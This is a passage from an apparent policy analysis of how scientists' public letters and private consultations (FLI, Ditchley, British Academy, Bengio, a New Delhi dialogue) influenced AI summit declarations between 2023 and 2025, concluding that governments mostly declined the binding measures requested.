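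| FLI proposal | 10 September 2023 | 52 | Sunak and Donelan, public letter | Draft clauses | None |
| British Academy roundtable | 12 October 2023 | 20 | British technology department, private | Discussion | Summary of themes |
| Consensus paper | 24 October 2023 | 8 | Policymakers, press and public | General demands | Press coverage |
| Ditchley statement | 31 October 2023 | 1 | Governments and press, after a private meeting | General demands | Press coverage |
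| New Delhi dialogue | By 14 November 2025 | At least 94 | Indian officials, private | Discussion and unpublished recommendations | None |

The Ditchley statement came out too late to influence the Declaration, but FLI's binding measures were also left out, even though FLI proposed them well in advance. Access to officials in London and New Delhi produced no documented change of wording either. The most likely reason in all these cases is that governments did not want to promise what the scientists were asking for. Better timing might still have helped with smaller matters, such as the interval between summits or the description of how AI might escape human control.

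Comparing public and private routes is less reliable, because governments choose their private advisers. Britain had decided to take frontier risks seriously before it appointed Bengio to the board, so his later chairmanship may reflect that decision as much as anything he said there. He is still the closest to a controlled case, because he used both routes in the same autumn. He publicly asked for licences and liability, and the government refused both. It later had him write a report that it already wanted.
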